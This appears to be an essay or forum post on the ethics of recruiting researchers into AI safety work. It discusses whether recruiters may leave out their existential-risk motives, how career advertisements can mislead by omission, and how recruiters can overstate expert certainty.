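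Another commenter suggested that a recruiter could start with claims that fit what researchers already believe and let them work out implications they hadn't considered. Months later, the researchers might be more open to arguments about existential risk, or might even come up with them on their own. The commenter also thought this approach was more respectful than pushing people to a conclusion, because it left them free to decide that the recruiter was wrong.

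The critic replied with alarm at a method that would work equally well for a false conclusion, and wanted people to choose arguments because they are true. If the arguments for AI risk would persuade people whether or not they were true, the critic thought the community should abandon them.

The first commenter answered that he had never suggested saying anything untrue. He said he would be happy for someone who thought AI posed no existential risk to use the same approach on him, and he expected the truest arguments to win if everyone used it. A third participant took a middle position, ruling out anything misleading but allowing recruiters to choose the tone, timing and topic that work best.

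The hope that truth will win seems too optimistic. A side with paid staff, retreats and fellowships to introduce its ideas gradually can win more people even if it is wrong. But the critic's rule of choosing true arguments is also incomplete. A recruiter with five minutes has to leave out almost everything, and may have several true arguments available. The rule doesn't determine which should come first.

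Leaving existential risk out of a recruiting pitch can be honest or doubtful, depending on the recruiter's reasons. *The role of academia in AI Safety* treats the risk as real but not needed to show that safety matters. It adds that the argument from existential risk can make people feel pressed to act on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, as its author felt when he first heard it. A recruiter who holds that view and leaves out extinction is giving a reason he thinks is sufficient. One commenter liked the idea of recruiting people without arguing about existential risk mostly because it would help to convince them of that risk later. For that commenter, the first conversation is part of a plan that the listener doesn't know about.

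Suppose a student turns down another PhD place to work on interpretability because a recruiter said that nobody understands how neural networks produce their answers. A year later, the student finds a post in which the recruiter explains that the real aim is to prevent extinction and that it is best to bring this up gradually. Everything the recruiter told the student was true, so a rule against false statements would not have helped.

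The student could still have a fair complaint. The funder may drop the project if it stops looking relevant to catastrophe, which matters to someone planning five years of work. Colleagues may also associate the student with a movement they dislike, a risk the student took on without knowing it. A former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab recalled that raising the dangers of advanced AI over lunch came across as distracting, rude and low-status.

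The omission isn't justified just because the student may by then share the recruiter's fear and not mind, since that reasoning would excuse any method of persuasion that works. A better test is whether the information would have changed the student's decision at the time. If the student only read a paper or spent a weekend on a problem, the omission probably did little harm. If the student was choosing a PhD, the recruiter should have shared the information before the student decided.

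Recruiters could usually disclose their motive in one sentence: "I work on this because I think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but you don't have to agree to find the problem worth solving." Amodei and colleagues treated superintelligence similarly in 2016. The sentence would probably lose some recruits. Recruiters could measure how many by adding it to a random half of their invitations. A year later, they could ask everyone who joined how much they trust the people who recruited them.

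Secrecy could also damage trust among people who never join. One forum writer proposed persuading capabilities researchers to move into safety through large numbers of personal conversations. A critic warned that the researchers might find an organised campaign like that strange or even unethical. A researcher who discovers that a friendly chat was part of the campaign may tell the rest of the department.

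The career framing can also mislead by omission. An advertisement that promises to launch a career may be accurate about the people who get in but omit that more than 2,000 applicants compete for about 120 places. Someone who leaves a job to prepare an application, and learns the odds only after being rejected, has much the same complaint as the student. The advertisement should include the acceptance rate and explain whom any figures for alumni jobs cover.

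Recruiters who appeal to duty are open about what they fear, but they can overstate how certain it is. A recruiter who tells a student that experts expect a catastrophe leaves out that about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk below 10%. The recruiter's sincerity doesn't excuse this, because the student is relying on them to describe what other people think. The recruiter can still say "I think it's 50%", as long as the student also hears that many researchers disagree and that nobody knows whether the proposed research will work. The same standard applies to reassurance. OpenAI's grant page called alignment a "solvable" problem, and a professor who moved a research group into alignment because of that claim would have reason to feel misled if the company had only been hopeful.
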